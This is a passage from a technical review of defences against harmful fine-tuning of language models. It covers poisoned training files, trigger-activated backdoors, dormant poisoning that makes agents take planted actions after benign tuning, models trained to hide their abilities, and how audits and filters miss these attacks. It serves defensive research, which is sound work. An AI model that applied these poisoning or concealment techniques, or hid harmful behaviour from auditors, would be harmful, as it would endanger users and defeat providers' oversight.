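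Suppose a provider stores 100 harmful prompts with refusals, and accepts an average rise in loss of up to 0.1. After fine-tuning, the loss is 1.9 higher on five of the prompts and unchanged on the other 95. The average rise is 5 × 1.9/100 = 0.095, so the model passes. But a rise of 1.9 makes a refusal nearly seven times less likely, and if the five prompts are the only ones about malware, the model may now help with malware. If the loss on each of the other 95 prompts had instead fallen by 0.1, those improvements would have offset the rise completely, and the average change would have been zero.

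In September 2026, *Beyond Average Safety* proposed chance-constrained fine-tuning, which limits how many safety examples may get worse. Let $\Delta_i$ be the rise in loss on safety example *i* compared with the aligned model. The constraint is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\Delta_i > \tau\} \le \alpha$$

The symbol **1** equals one if an example's loss has risen by more than τ and zero otherwise. In the main experiments τ is 0.1 and α is 0.05, so the loss may rise by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of the safety examples.

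A count jumps from one whole number to the next, which gives training no gradient to follow. The method therefore replaces it with a ramp of slope *b*:

$$g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(1 + b(\Delta_i - \tau),\, 0\big) - \alpha \le 0$$

Each example that exceeds τ adds more than 1 to the sum, so the ramp never undercounts these examples. A model that satisfies this version therefore also satisfies the original constraint.

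The chosen settings have an odd consequence, which the paper does not mention. With *b* = 10 and τ = 0.1, the 1 and the *b*τ cancel, and each term is simply ten times the rise in loss, or zero if the loss has fallen. The constraint becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(\Delta_i,\, 0) \le 0.005$$

So the method does control an average. It is a better average than the usual one because improvements can't cancel out failures, and the limit is very strict. The five bad prompts in the example give 0.095, nineteen times the limit. The original count would have let them through, since exactly 5% of the prompts got worse. The paper describes the correction as concentrating on examples near or above the threshold, but at these settings every example whose loss has risen gets the same weight, whether the rise is 0.001 or 1.9.

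Raising α, the permitted share of failures, from 0.01 to 0.2 produced no clear trend in the harmful score, which stayed between 30.0% and 32.0%. This also suggests that the permitted share isn't what makes the method work.

### Correcting the update

The method enforces the constraint at every step. Ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights in the direction −∇*L*, where *L* is the loss on the customer's data. Chance-constrained fine-tuning looks for the nearest direction *d* that satisfies

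$$\nabla g \cdot d \le -\kappa\, g$$

The left side is the rate at which *g* would change. If *g* is below zero, the model is within its safety limit and *g* may rise a little. If *g* is above zero, it has to fall. The constant κ sets how much of the remaining slack one step may use up. The solution is

$$d = -\nabla L - \lambda \nabla g, \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\kappa g - \nabla g \cdot \nabla L}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\right)$$

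The gradients here are the same as in the A-GEM example, (3, −1) for the customer's data and (0, 2) for the constraint, and κ is 1. The ordinary direction is (−3, 1), which would raise *g* at a rate of 2.

- If *g* is −0.5, the permitted rate is 0.5. The formula gives λ = (−0.5 + 2)/4 = 0.375, and the direction becomes (−3, 0.25).
- If *g* is +0.5, it must fall at a rate of 0.5. Then λ = (0.5 + 2)/4 = 0.625, and the direction becomes (−3, −0.25).
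- If *g* is −3, the model has slack to spare. The numerator is negative, λ is zero, and training proceeds as usual.

A-GEM would return (−3, 0) in all three cases, so this correction constrains the update less than A-GEM when the model is safe and more when it is not. Like SafeGrad and Dark Experience Replay (DER), it can push a damaged model back towards refusing.

The guarantee that the model stays within its limit holds for exact gradients and very small steps. In the experiments, each step estimates *g* from ten safety examples, so a failure on a rare kind of request may go unnoticed for many steps. The extra calculation roughly doubles the time per step of undefended fine-tuning, while SafeGrad multiplies it by 2.38 and Lisa adds almost nothing.

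### A re-test of seven defences

The most useful part of *Beyond Average Safety* may be its comparison with seven earlier defences, all run on newer models under the same conditions with three random seeds each. Four are Vaccine, Booster, Lisa and SafeGrad. Two others, AsFT and SaLoRA, limit changes to the adapter during fine-tuning. AsFT penalises changes that stray from the direction of the original alignment, and SaLoRA removes a precomputed safety direction from every gradient. The seventh, SafeLoRA, repairs the adapter after fine-tuning.

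Each fine-tuning file had 1,000 examples, and training made 20 passes. These are the harmful scores for Qwen-3.5-4B on film reviews (SST-2):

| Harmful score by poison ratio | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 42.5% | 43.7% | 51.6% | 54.6% |
| Vaccine | 57.5% | 60.4% | 66.5% | 68.8% |
| Booster | 46.4% | 49.3% | 60.0% | 66.5% |
| SaLoRA | 43.0% | 46.7% | 53.6% | 54.0% |
| Lisa | 39.5% | 42.1% | 44.7% | 48.9% |
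| SafeGrad | 37.7% | 39.3% | 41.5% | 44.5% |
| AsFT | 37.8% | 37.4% | 36.0% | 37.1% |
| SafeLoRA | 35.1% | 36.1% | 36.4% | 36.3% |
| Chance-constrained | 31.1% | 32.5% | 33.9% | 34.0% |

Vaccine and Booster did worse than no defence at every ratio. The same happened with this model on maths problems and a news-sorting task, so the result is not a quirk of one dataset.

Other teams have found much the same for Vaccine. It did worse than ordinary alignment on all three models in PATCHER's tests. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on Llama-2, Vaccine's harmful score on film reviews was 44.2%, compared with 36.3% for undefended fine-tuning. The case against Booster is weaker, because it cut the score to 14.3% in the same tests.

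It is unclear from the re-test what went wrong. The researchers gave Vaccine and Booster 20 passes of alignment training, following the original recipes, and gave every other method 3. They did not report how harmful the Vaccine and Booster models were before fine-tuning on the customer's data. The long alignment may already have damaged the 4-billion-parameter model, in which case little of the failure happened during fine-tuning. On the two larger models, with half the film-review data poisoned, both defences did slightly better than no defence.

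The results on film reviews understate how much accuracy is lost in keeping harmful scores low. On maths problems with half the file poisoned, models trained with AsFT and SafeLoRA again had low harmful scores, but they solved fewer than 14% of the problems. The aligned model had solved 17% before fine-tuning on the customer's data, so these two defences kept it safe largely by preventing it from learning the task.

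| Qwen-3.5-4B on GSM8K | Harmful score, 5% poison | Accuracy | Harmful score, 50% poison | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 47.0% | 66.5% | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| SafeGrad | 41.5% | 62.3% | 49.5% | 54.2% |
| Chance-constrained | 38.6% | 39.5% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

The chance-constrained model learned some maths, and the researchers argue that it is the most accurate of the methods that keep harm at the aligned level. A provider might still choose SafeGrad. At 5% poison, which is much closer to what a careful attacker would use, SafeGrad's harmful score was only three points higher than the chance-constrained model's, and it solved over 50% more problems.

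### A doubtful reference point

Chance-constrained fine-tuning measures everything against the aligned model, so it can be only as good as that model. Here the alignment stage made two of the three models worse:

| Harmful score, film reviews | Original model | "Aligned" reference | Undefended, 50% poison | Chance-constrained, 50% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 43.0% | 35.0% | 54.6% | 34.0% |
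| Qwen-3.5-9B | 43.4% | 54.6% | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 78.6% | 91.0% | 77.6% |

The original models were instruction-tuned releases, already safety-trained by their developers. The researchers trained them further on 5,000 BeaverTails answers labelled safe. One plausible explanation is that this training replaced the models' existing refusals with worse ones learned from the 2023 dataset.

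Whatever the cause, the comparison is much less convincing for those two models. On Llama, the method kept the harmful score within a point of the reference, as intended. But a provider would hardly want to preserve a reference that is harmful 78.6% of the time when the original model scored 55.3%. The obvious missing test would use the original model as the reference and skip the extra alignment. The larger Qwen model gives another reason for doubt, since AsFT and SafeLoRA did no worse than the new method on film reviews, scoring 52.9% and 53.1%.

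The researchers' scoring method also makes differences in harm look larger. They counted an answer as harmful if a classifier gave any category of harm a probability above 0.4. The original Llama's median answer scored 0.435, so a small shift in tone could move a large share of the answers across the threshold.

That leaves Qwen-3.5-4B as the fairest test. On this model, chance-constrained fine-tuning had the lowest harmful score on film reviews at every poison ratio. The method was designed to protect the worst cases better, but whether it does so is less clear. With half the data poisoned, one in ten of its answers had a harm probability above 0.726, compared with 0.721 for SafeLoRA.

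### Antibody

Nguyen and colleagues presented Antibody at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. It reduces the influence of whole examples. The part that works before fine-tuning is close to Booster. During the customer's job, Antibody compares how likely the model is to give the target answer *y* with how likely it is to give a stock refusal, and turns the result into a weight:

$$r_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{refusal}} \mid x_i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{r_j}}$$

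The weights are normalised over the examples in the current batch. If four examples have scores of 2, 2, 1 and −3, their weights are about 0.42, 0.42, 0.15 and 0.003, where ordinary training would give each of them 0.25. An aligned model assigns a high probability to refusing a harmful request, so a harmful example gets a low score and the model barely learns from it.

Like the Bayesian Data Scheduler, Antibody recalculates the weight of each example during training. It needs no safety examples during the customer's job because it uses the model's own refusals to identify harmful examples. But if some harmful examples get through and the model starts to refuse less, later harmful examples will get higher weights. During the alignment stage, Antibody therefore shifts the model's parameters one simulated step towards harmful behaviour and trains the model to refuse from there.

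Nguyen and colleagues added the parts one at a time, using Llama-2 and a maths file in which 20% of the examples were poisoned. The harmful score was 23.9% with no defence, 13.0% with the Booster-like alignment, 4.4% after adding the weights, and 1.2% after adding the rehearsal as well. As the poison ratio rose from 0 to 25%, the full method's score stayed between 0.95% and 1.29%, while the undefended score rose from 2.05% to 27.85%. Accuracy on maths problems was also three to four points higher than without a defence.

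The defence worked less well on a file of general instructions. After 100 training passes instead of 20, the harmful score was 24.2%, compared with 39.5% for undefended training and 11.4% for Lisa. This was a single run. One likely reason is that general instructions vary much more than maths problems, so it is harder to tell harmless examples from harmful ones by comparing them with a refusal.

Antibody's weights also have to add up to one, so the model would learn a file of only harmful examples at full strength. Antibody's original tests stop at 25% poison, but *Beyond Average Safety* tested it at 50% on three newer models. On film reviews, Antibody's harmful scores were 27.3%, 33.0% and 47.0%, much better than those of the paper's own method. On maths problems, they rose from 20.4%, 22.4% and 42.6% before the attack to 51.9%, 49.2% and 72.1% after it.

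Answer length may be part of the reason. Antibody's derivation assumes that answers have similar lengths. A film-review label is one word, and a trained model can give it a probability close to 1. A worked maths solution has many tokens, each of which lowers its total probability, so it may score little better than a harmful answer. The good maths results on Llama-2 count against this explanation, though they came from less heavily poisoned files.

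When the researchers kept Antibody's aligned models but used their own constraint instead of its weights, the maths scores fell to 34.7%, 34.1% and 54.3%. On film reviews, the same swap made all three models more harmful.

Antibody's alignment stage took 5.81 hours in the original tests, compared with one hour for ordinary alignment. A provider runs this stage only once. Each customer's fine-tuning job took 0.46 hours instead of 0.26.

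### When the poison is already in the model

All these methods assume that the model was sound before fine-tuning. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (Lee, Patil and colleagues, October 2026) considers the case where it was not. In dormant poisoning, an attacker releases an open-weight model that behaves safely, but has trained it to become harmful when someone later fine-tunes it on harmless data. A company that downloads the model and tunes it on clean data therefore ends up with a dangerous one. Filtering the data cannot prevent this because it contains nothing harmful to remove.

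Earlier work had shown this for models that answer questions. Lee and colleagues extended it to agents and found that one model could hide several harmful behaviours at once. An agent built on Qwen3-4B took the planted actions in 1.0% of tests when it was released and in 98.7% after fine-tuning on ordinary tool-use examples. The harmful behaviour also spread to tools that the attacker had not used in training.

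A company in this position has no clean reference model to compare with. Dual-Reference SFT, for example, would take the poisoned model as its safe reference. But the attacker has to keep the released model well behaved to avoid detection, and Lee and colleagues use that good behaviour as the standard. Before training, they use the model to build a safety buffer of 50 entries. Each entry contains a harmful request, the model's response to it, and a harmless version of the request, also written by the model. If the harmful request is to install software from an untrusted link, the harmless version might be to open the official download page. They keep an entry only if the model responds differently to the two versions.

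The defence, called LookAhead, then does the following at each training step:

1. Compute the gradient of the customer's loss and take a trial step, using only the sign of the gradient for each weight.
2. At the trial weights, measure how likely the stored response is for the harmful request and for its harmless version.
3. Add a penalty if the response has become less likely than at release for the harmful request, or more likely for the harmless one.
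4. Compute the real update with the penalty included.

In symbols, the loss is

$$L_{\text{user}}(\theta) + \mu\, \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ \max(\delta_i, 0) + \max(\tilde\delta_i, 0) \Big]$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the rise in the loss of the stored response on the harmful request, and $\tilde\delta_i$ is the fall in its loss on the harmless version. The constant μ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term in the bracket is the quantity that chance-constrained fine-tuning limits at its usual settings. The second term is new and guards against over-refusal.

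| Harmful responses or actions | At release | Undefended fine-tuning | LookAhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, text | 3.0% | 92.5% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, text | 0.0% | 61.5% | 1.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B, text | 0.0% | 82.5% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, agent | 14.0% | 93.9% | 3.5% |
| Granite-4.2-8B, agent | 13.2% | 90.2% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, agent that reads the screen | 23.3% | 80.3% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, agent that reads the screen | 8.3% | 64.5% | 0.0% |

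The figures for agents are averages over two sets of tests. For every agent, LookAhead left the rate of harmful actions no higher than it had been at release.

LookAhead's over-refusal on the text models was between 2.0% and 7.6%. Simply mixing the same 50 entries into the training data also stopped the harmful answers, but over-refusal then ranged from 20.0% to 56.0%. The harmless versions account for much of the difference. Without them, LookAhead's over-refusal on Qwen3-4B rose from 2.0% to 25.6%. This suggests that adding harmless versions could be an easy way to reduce over-refusal in other defences that replay stored refusals, such as DER.

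LookAhead also helped an unpoisoned model. Fine-tuning the clean Qwen3-4B on maths problems raised its ASR from 0.5% to 9.5%, an example of benign drift, but with LookAhead the ASR was 0.0%. Over-refusal rose from 3.6% to 9.6%, so an honest company using LookAhead on a clean model would see it refuse more harmless requests.

Since the standard comes from a model that an attacker made, the buffer may contain bad entries. For the text model, replacing half of the entries with harmful responses raised the ASR only from 1.0% to 3.0%. The agent based on Qwen2.5-VL was much more sensitive. It took the planted actions in 6.4% of tests with no entries replaced, 20.8% with a quarter replaced, and 49.1% with half replaced. Some of the agent's original entries were probably bad too, since an outside model judged only 78% of the responses safe.

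The harmful requests in the buffer come from publicly available safety datasets, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the defence may depend on how well these cover the risks users will encounter. They tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned only on harmless files, so it is unknown how well the method works when the customer's data also contains poisoned examples.

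## Auditing the fine-tuned model

After training, the provider can test the model before anyone uses it. The usual test is to send the model a few hundred harmful requests. This misses harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, because none of the requests contains the trigger.

Guessing the trigger is rarely practical. Suppose it is one word from a vocabulary of 50,000. A tester who adds a different random word to each of 1,000 harmful requests has a 2% chance of finding it. If the trigger is two words in a fixed order, there are 2.5 billion possibilities.

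*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) reports an audit in which a backdoored model gave harmful answers to 6.3% of a standard set of requests without the trigger and 40.3% with it. A model tuned on harmless Alpaca data scored 7.3% on the same kind of test. The comparison is rough because the two models started from different versions of GPT-4, but a provider using only the standard test, without the trigger, would have thought the backdoored model slightly safer.

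The customer's file usually reveals the trigger, because the model has to learn it from the training examples. An auditor who can read the file therefore has a much better starting point than random guessing.

### An agent that investigates the job

Egler and colleagues gave this work to an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The agent has access to the training file, the model before fine-tuning and the model after it. It can use its tools in any order and as often as it likes:

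- read individual training examples
- get a summary of the whole file, made in chunks so that a few bad examples don't go unread
- put the same question to both models and compare the answers
- run the standard HEx-PHI set of harmful requests
- run HEx-PHI in an adapted form, for instance with a suspected trigger added
- write and run code

The agent then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10 and explains its reasons. In a successful audit, the agent typically notices a pattern in the training examples and tests it on both the original and the tuned model. One tuned model gave harmful answers to 84% of requests under the conditions its training data suggested, and to 10% under normal conditions. The original model gave no harmful answers even under the suspicious conditions, so the fine-tuning must have caused the harmful behaviour.

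The researchers tested the agent on thirteen models they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Eight were adversarial and covered six categories of attack: jailbreak prompts, concealed communication, backdoors, narrow harmful training whose effects spread to other subjects, a few poisoned examples in a large file, and harmful traits passed on through harmless-looking data. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nothing in most of their training files. The other five models were benign. Two were trained on general instructions, and the other three on protein data, Kashmiri texts, and deliberately insecure code meant for teaching.

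For each combination of tools, the agent audited every model 20 times, which gave 160 audits of adversarial models and 100 of benign ones. The table shows the share of adversarial audits that scored above the alarm threshold, with the threshold set to allow no false alarms, 1% or 5%:

| What the agent could use | 0% false alarms | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
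| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training file | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| File and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| File, questions, standard test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| File, questions, adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| File, questions, summaries | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| File, questions, adapted test, summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of these and code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

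Questioning the models was nearly useless without the fine-tuning data file, because the auditing agent had no basis for choosing its questions. The file was the most useful single source, but the agent could easily miss a small amount of poison if it sampled only a few examples. Summaries of the file solved that problem. Running code helped the agent test for concealed communication.

The best detection rate at a 1% false positive rate was 56.2%, or 90 of the 160 adversarial audits. With all the tools, the agent caught each attack in at least some audits, but its success varied a lot between attacks. It did worst on harmful traits passed on through harmless-looking data, which left little in the file to notice. The 56.2% counts all eight attacks equally, whereas a real attacker would choose the kind that auditors miss most often.

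### One false alarm in a hundred

The last two rows of the table look very odd. Removing the code tool cuts detection from 56.2% to 4.2% at the 1% threshold but changes it by less than one point at the 5% threshold. The benefit of running code is unlikely to differ that much between the two thresholds.

The difference between 4.2% and 56.2% is probably due to the small number of benign audits, since one or two high scores by chance could produce it. With 100 benign audits, a 1% limit allows only one false alarm. If one more benign audit happens to score 9, the provider has to raise the threshold to 10, which most of the attacks don't reach.

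The 1% false-alarm rate is very uncertain. One false alarm in 100 independent audits would be compatible with a true rate between about 0.03% and 5.4% (a 95% confidence interval). But the audits weren't independent, since they covered only five models, 20 times each. A sixth benign model with some strange feature could have set off the alarm in most of its audits. The researchers also chose the threshold of 9 using the same audits they used to report the detection rate.

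On these figures, a cautious provider might prefer the combination of file, questions and adapted test. It caught 45.3% with no false alarms, although the true false-alarm rate could still be around 3%.

### Benign models that really were less safe

Some of the high scores for benign models were justified. The agent found that the protein model answered some dangerous biological questions that the original refused. The model tuned on Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests in that language, though its answers were mostly incoherent. The model trained on insecure code meant for teaching also wrote insecure code when nobody had asked for it. In one audit, the agent got a harmful answer from the Alpaca model by disguising the request.

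Egler and colleagues count a high score for any of these models as a false positive, because nobody had tuned them to do harm. That makes sense if the aim is to catch attackers. But an auditor can't tell from a model what the customer intended, and a provider deciding whether to release the protein model would want to know about its unsafe answers either way.

This also limits how much a better auditor can help. It will find more hidden attacks, but also more weaknesses in models that have merely drifted. The researchers acknowledge that a strong auditor can jailbreak a benign model. A fairer measure would be how much harder the original model is to break with the same effort.

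### Why most alarms would be wrong

Suppose that customers submit 100,000 fine-tuning jobs and 100 of them are malicious. The audit catches 56.2% of the malicious jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{100 \times 0.562}{100 \times 0.562 + 99{,}900 \times 0.01} = \frac{56.2}{56.2 + 999} \approx 0.053$$

The provider catches about 56 attackers, misses 44 and raises about 999 false alarms, so only about 5% of its alarms are right. If each alarm takes an hour of staff time to review, the provider needs nearly 19 hours of review for every attacker it catches.

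This happens because honest jobs are so much more common. If 1,000 of the 100,000 jobs were malicious, about 36% of the alarms would be right with exactly the same audit. Nobody has published the real share. The result depends just as heavily on the uncertain false positive rate:

| True false positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 30 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 36% |
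| 1% | 999 | 5% |
| 5.4% | 5,395 | 1% |

The top and bottom rows are the two ends of the confidence interval, so a provider can't tell from the experiment whether most alarms would be right or almost none would be.

### What a provider can do with an alarm

Only about one in nineteen flagged jobs is malicious, so a flag alone doesn't justify closing an account. The audit is still useful because the rate among all jobs is one in 1,000, and the provider now has to examine only about 1% of them closely.

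Automated audits are cheap enough to run on every job. An audit that used only the file and questions to both models took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120. The full set of tools costs more. If an audit raises an alarm, the provider could hold back the model while doing a slower check.

The agent's report makes that check much easier. If it includes a suspected trigger, a reviewer can test the claim by putting the same harmful requests to both models, with and without the trigger. A reviewer who confirms unsafe behaviour but finds no sign of intent could offer to repair the model or retrain it with a defence. The customer may be able to explain an odd-looking file, or may not have known about the poison.

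Another option is to run a second audit and flag a job only if both audits raise an alarm. If their errors were independent, this would catch about 32 of the 100 malicious jobs and leave about ten false alarms, so roughly three quarters of the flagged jobs would be malicious. In practice the errors would often repeat, because a harmless file that looks strange in the first audit would also look strange in the second.

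Repeating the audit does seem to help, though. Egler and colleagues also ran ten audits of the same model and gave the results to a main agent, which investigated further before assigning a final score. With only the file and questions, this method caught 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent. Inconsistency between audits therefore probably explains much of the single agent's poor performance. Using the method costs at least ten times as much per job.

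An adaptive attacker might try to mislead the auditor. The team tried to distract it and failed, but they expect that a sophisticated attacker may succeed.

### Audits from 2026

Reading the file works less well when the poisoned examples look innocent, so two newer methods examine only the models. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a model to describe what it has learned. They first fine-tune hundreds of copies of Llama-3.3-70B, each to have a known behaviour, such as adding spelling mistakes when someone asks for corrections. They then train a single LoRA adapter that makes every copy describe its behaviour when asked. An auditor can attach the same adapter to a new fine-tuned model and ask the model to describe anything unusual about itself.

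The team tested the adapter on nine models with concealed harmful behaviour of a kind missing from its training. The adapter identified the behaviour in 57.8% of runs, and at least once for seven of the nine models. This test was easier than the one behind Egler's 56.2%, because a run succeeded if any of five guesses was right, every model was poisoned, and there was no matching test on clean models. Shenoy and colleagues admit that the adapter has a high false positive rate and often reports behaviours from its own training that the model doesn't have. In a related test, 33.0% of answers from models trained to hide their abilities mentioned hiding them, as did 15.8% of answers from other models. For now, the adapter is more useful for suggesting what an investigator should check than for deciding which models to block.

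Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, look for a different kind of poisoning, in which the attacker makes a model insert chosen content into its answers on one type of task. There is no trigger phrase, since the task itself sets off the behaviour. The auditor needs only to query the model before and after fine-tuning:

1. Collect prompts from 141 types of task and let the original model begin an answer to each.
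2. At every token of that answer, compare the two models' probabilities for the next token, *p* and *q*.
3. Pick the three tasks on which the models differ most.
4. Sample 90 answers per task from each model, and raise an alarm if some new phrase turns up in at least 60% of the tuned model's answers and none of the original's.

The difference in step 2 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$$

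where KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. *D* is zero if the two models agree exactly.

The team poisoned 108 Llama models by mixing 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples into 1,000 clean ones. The audit identified the right task for 56 of the models, including 45 of the 53 in which the attack had worked. It also flagged one of 30 clean models, a false-alarm rate of about 3%. At that rate, there would be over 3,000 false alarms in the example of 100,000 jobs.

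Both comparisons with the original model were necessary. When the team searched the tuned model's answers without checking them against the original's, the search flagged 28 of the 30 clean models. When they searched all 141 tasks instead of the three most changed, the audit flagged 21 clean models and identified the right task for only 16 poisoned ones, because ordinary fine-tuning also teaches a model to repeat itself. One clean model was flagged for using "make sure" in most of its summaries.

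The audit also works less well when the training data is varied. When the clean examples came from 40 or 100 types of task instead of 20, it identified the right task for at most 2 of 12 poisoned models, down from 8. And because it looks for repeated phrases, it may find nothing in a model whose only change is that it no longer refuses requests.

### MetaDefense and checks at answer time

An audit has to find the trigger before the attacker uses it. A provider that hosts the model can also check each request as it arrives. If the backdoor removes refusals, the attacker must send the trigger with a harmful request to use it, and the provider can recognise the request as harmful without knowing which part is the trigger.

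*MetaDefense* comes from an observation about disguised requests. Jiang and Pan (2025), in *MetaDefense*, found that models which answered disguised harmful requests still represented them differently from harmless ones. They therefore trained the model, during alignment, to label requests and unfinished answers as harmful or harmless. The customer fine-tunes this model in the usual way. When someone later sends a request, the provider does the following:

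1. Before the model answers, ask it to label the request. If "harmful" is the more likely label, refuse.
2. Otherwise, let the model write *k* tokens and ask it to label the answer so far.
3. Stop if the answer looks harmful. If not, continue for another *k* tokens and check again.

The interval depends on the probability of the label "harmless":

$$k = \gamma \, P(\text{harmless})$$

With γ set to 32, the model writes about 29 tokens between checks if that probability is 0.9, and about 18 if it is 0.55.

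The researchers tuned Llama-2-7B on three ordinary tasks with a tenth of the data poisoned. They tested it with plain harmful requests and with three kinds of disguise that the alignment data did not include. In the disguised tests, the poisoned training examples used the same disguise as the test requests, so it worked much like a trigger. The figures are average attack success rates (ASRs):

| | Plain | Disguise A | Disguise B | Disguise C |
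|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended fine-tuning | 38.8% | 78.2% | 58.9% | 60.2% |
| Booster | 3.5% | 63.6% | 50.1% | 54.5% |
| Booster with Llama Guard | 2.6% | 22.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| Separate classifier | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| MetaDefense | 1.0% | 1.7% | 7.2% | 4.1% |

Booster worked against plain requests but gave little protection against disguised ones, where MetaDefense did far better. On two smaller models, attacks succeeded between 0.1% and 11.1% of the time against MetaDefense. With MetaDefense, accuracy on the customer's tasks stayed close to that of undefended fine-tuning.

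MetaDefense also kept the attack success rate (ASR) low when the attack became stronger. In one test, the ASR never exceeded 1.0% as the poison ratio rose from 0 to 0.3. In another, extending the fine-tuning from 20 passes to 100 raised the ASR from 41.4% to 74.3% without MetaDefense, but only from 2.0% to 2.4% with it. After the attack, GPT-3.5 Turbo, tuned through OpenAI's service, had an ASR of 54.0% without MetaDefense and 1.5% with it.

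The check on the request provides most of the protection. Used alone, it gave ASRs between 1.4% and 7.5%, compared with 10.4% to 32.8% for the check on the unfinished answer. Adding the second check to the first made only a small difference. When a backdoor uses an innocent request, as in Pallakonda's credential-stealing agent, the first check has nothing to detect, so only the weaker check can help.

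The separate classifier in the table, a second model that judges requests, did better than MetaDefense in every column. It needed twice the memory, 52.6 gigabytes instead of 26.3, which is why Jiang and Pan wanted one model to both answer requests and judge them. The customer's data cannot change a separate classifier, but MetaDefense puts the check in the weights that the customer trains, so an adaptive attacker could try to corrupt it. Jiang and Pan tested a simple attack of this kind, and the ASR stayed at or below 0.2%, though a determined attacker would presumably try harder.

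*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) supports the idea behind MetaDefense. After harmful fine-tuning, three code-writing models complied with the vast majority of harmful requests, but a simple classifier applied to their later layers could separate harmful requests from benign ones almost perfectly. However, the paper trained a new classifier on each tuned model, whereas MetaDefense needs a check learned before fine-tuning to still work afterwards.

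MetaDefense's false positive rates were low, between 0% and 1.4%, but the harmless requests were film reviews, news stories and maths problems, few of which resemble anything harmful. The tests don't show how often it would refuse questions from a poison control centre. A false alarm here does much less harm than one in an audit, since the customer loses one answer instead of the whole model.

The checks add almost no time. An average maths problem took 3.67 seconds with them, compared with 3.62 seconds for a model fine-tuned without the defence, and harmful requests finished much sooner because the model stopped early. But the protection lasts only while the provider runs the checks, and anyone who has the weights can skip them.

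### Two later versions of the idea

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, add the defence after the customer's training, so the poisoned examples can't train against it directly. They find the two layers of the original model that most strengthen and most weaken refusals, and train a small safety adapter on those layers with 100 harmful prompts and refusals. The provider then switches the adapter on only for suspicious requests. It compares the model's internal state *r* for a request *x* with its states for known harmful and benign prompts, *h* and *b*:

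$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[\cos\big(r(x), h_i\big) - \cos\big(r(x), b_i\big)\Big]$$

If a request's average similarity is 0.62 to the harmful prompts and 0.55 to the benign ones, its score is the difference, 0.07. Any score above zero switches on the adapter. Other requests go to the customer's model unchanged, so the defence hardly affects task accuracy.

On film reviews, SLDR cut the average harmful score from 11.5% to 0.08%, and the score stayed near zero even when 90% of the data was poisoned. Accuracy was 92.3%, compared with 92.4% without a defence. However, the attack was fairly weak, and the Bayesian Data Scheduler also reduced the score, to 1.7%. Mistral-7B was a harder test. Its harmful score was 49.4% without a defence, 8.6% with the scheduler and 0.1% with SLDR. The poisoned examples in these tests had no trigger.

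*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to generate a separate small safety classifier for each tuned model. The network takes the model's internal activations on a few task prompts and outputs the classifier's weights. The classifier runs alongside the model, adds 3% to 4% to its size, and triggers a refusal when it detects a harmful request. On models tuned with datasets not used to train the network, the share of harmful responses fell from 19–31% to below 1%.

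Those datasets covered ordinary material such as maths, code and general instructions, so the result concerns benign drift. An attacker's file could change the activations in ways that the network's training did not cover. HyperSafe's tests included no poisoned models, so they do not show whether the classifier would still work on one.

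## Combining the defences

No defence described so far handles every kind of damaging training data, so a provider would have to use several at once. The table below grades the main kinds of defence against four threats. Plain poison means openly harmful examples without a trigger, and harmless-looking poison means harmless examples chosen because they weaken refusals. Grades marked "tested" come from published experiments, while those marked "expected" are inferred only from how the method works. "Partial" means that a defence prevents some of the damage, or that results vary widely within a group of defences.

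| Defence | Benign drift | Plain poison | Triggered poison | Harmless-looking poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthening the model beforehand | Tested: poor | Tested: partial | Tested: poor | Expected: poor |
| Content filter | Expected: poor | Tested: partial | Expected: partial | Tested: partial |
| Filter that scores the effect on refusals | Tested: partial | Tested: partial | Expected: poor | Tested: good |
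| Safety examples throughout training | Tested: good | Tested: partial | Tested: partial | Expected: partial |
| Standard refusal test afterwards | Tested: good | Tested: good | Tested: poor | Tested: partial |
| Auditing agent with the training file | Tested: partial | Tested: partial | Tested: partial | Tested: poor |
| Check on each request | Tested: good | Tested: good | Tested: good if the request itself is harmful | Expected: good |

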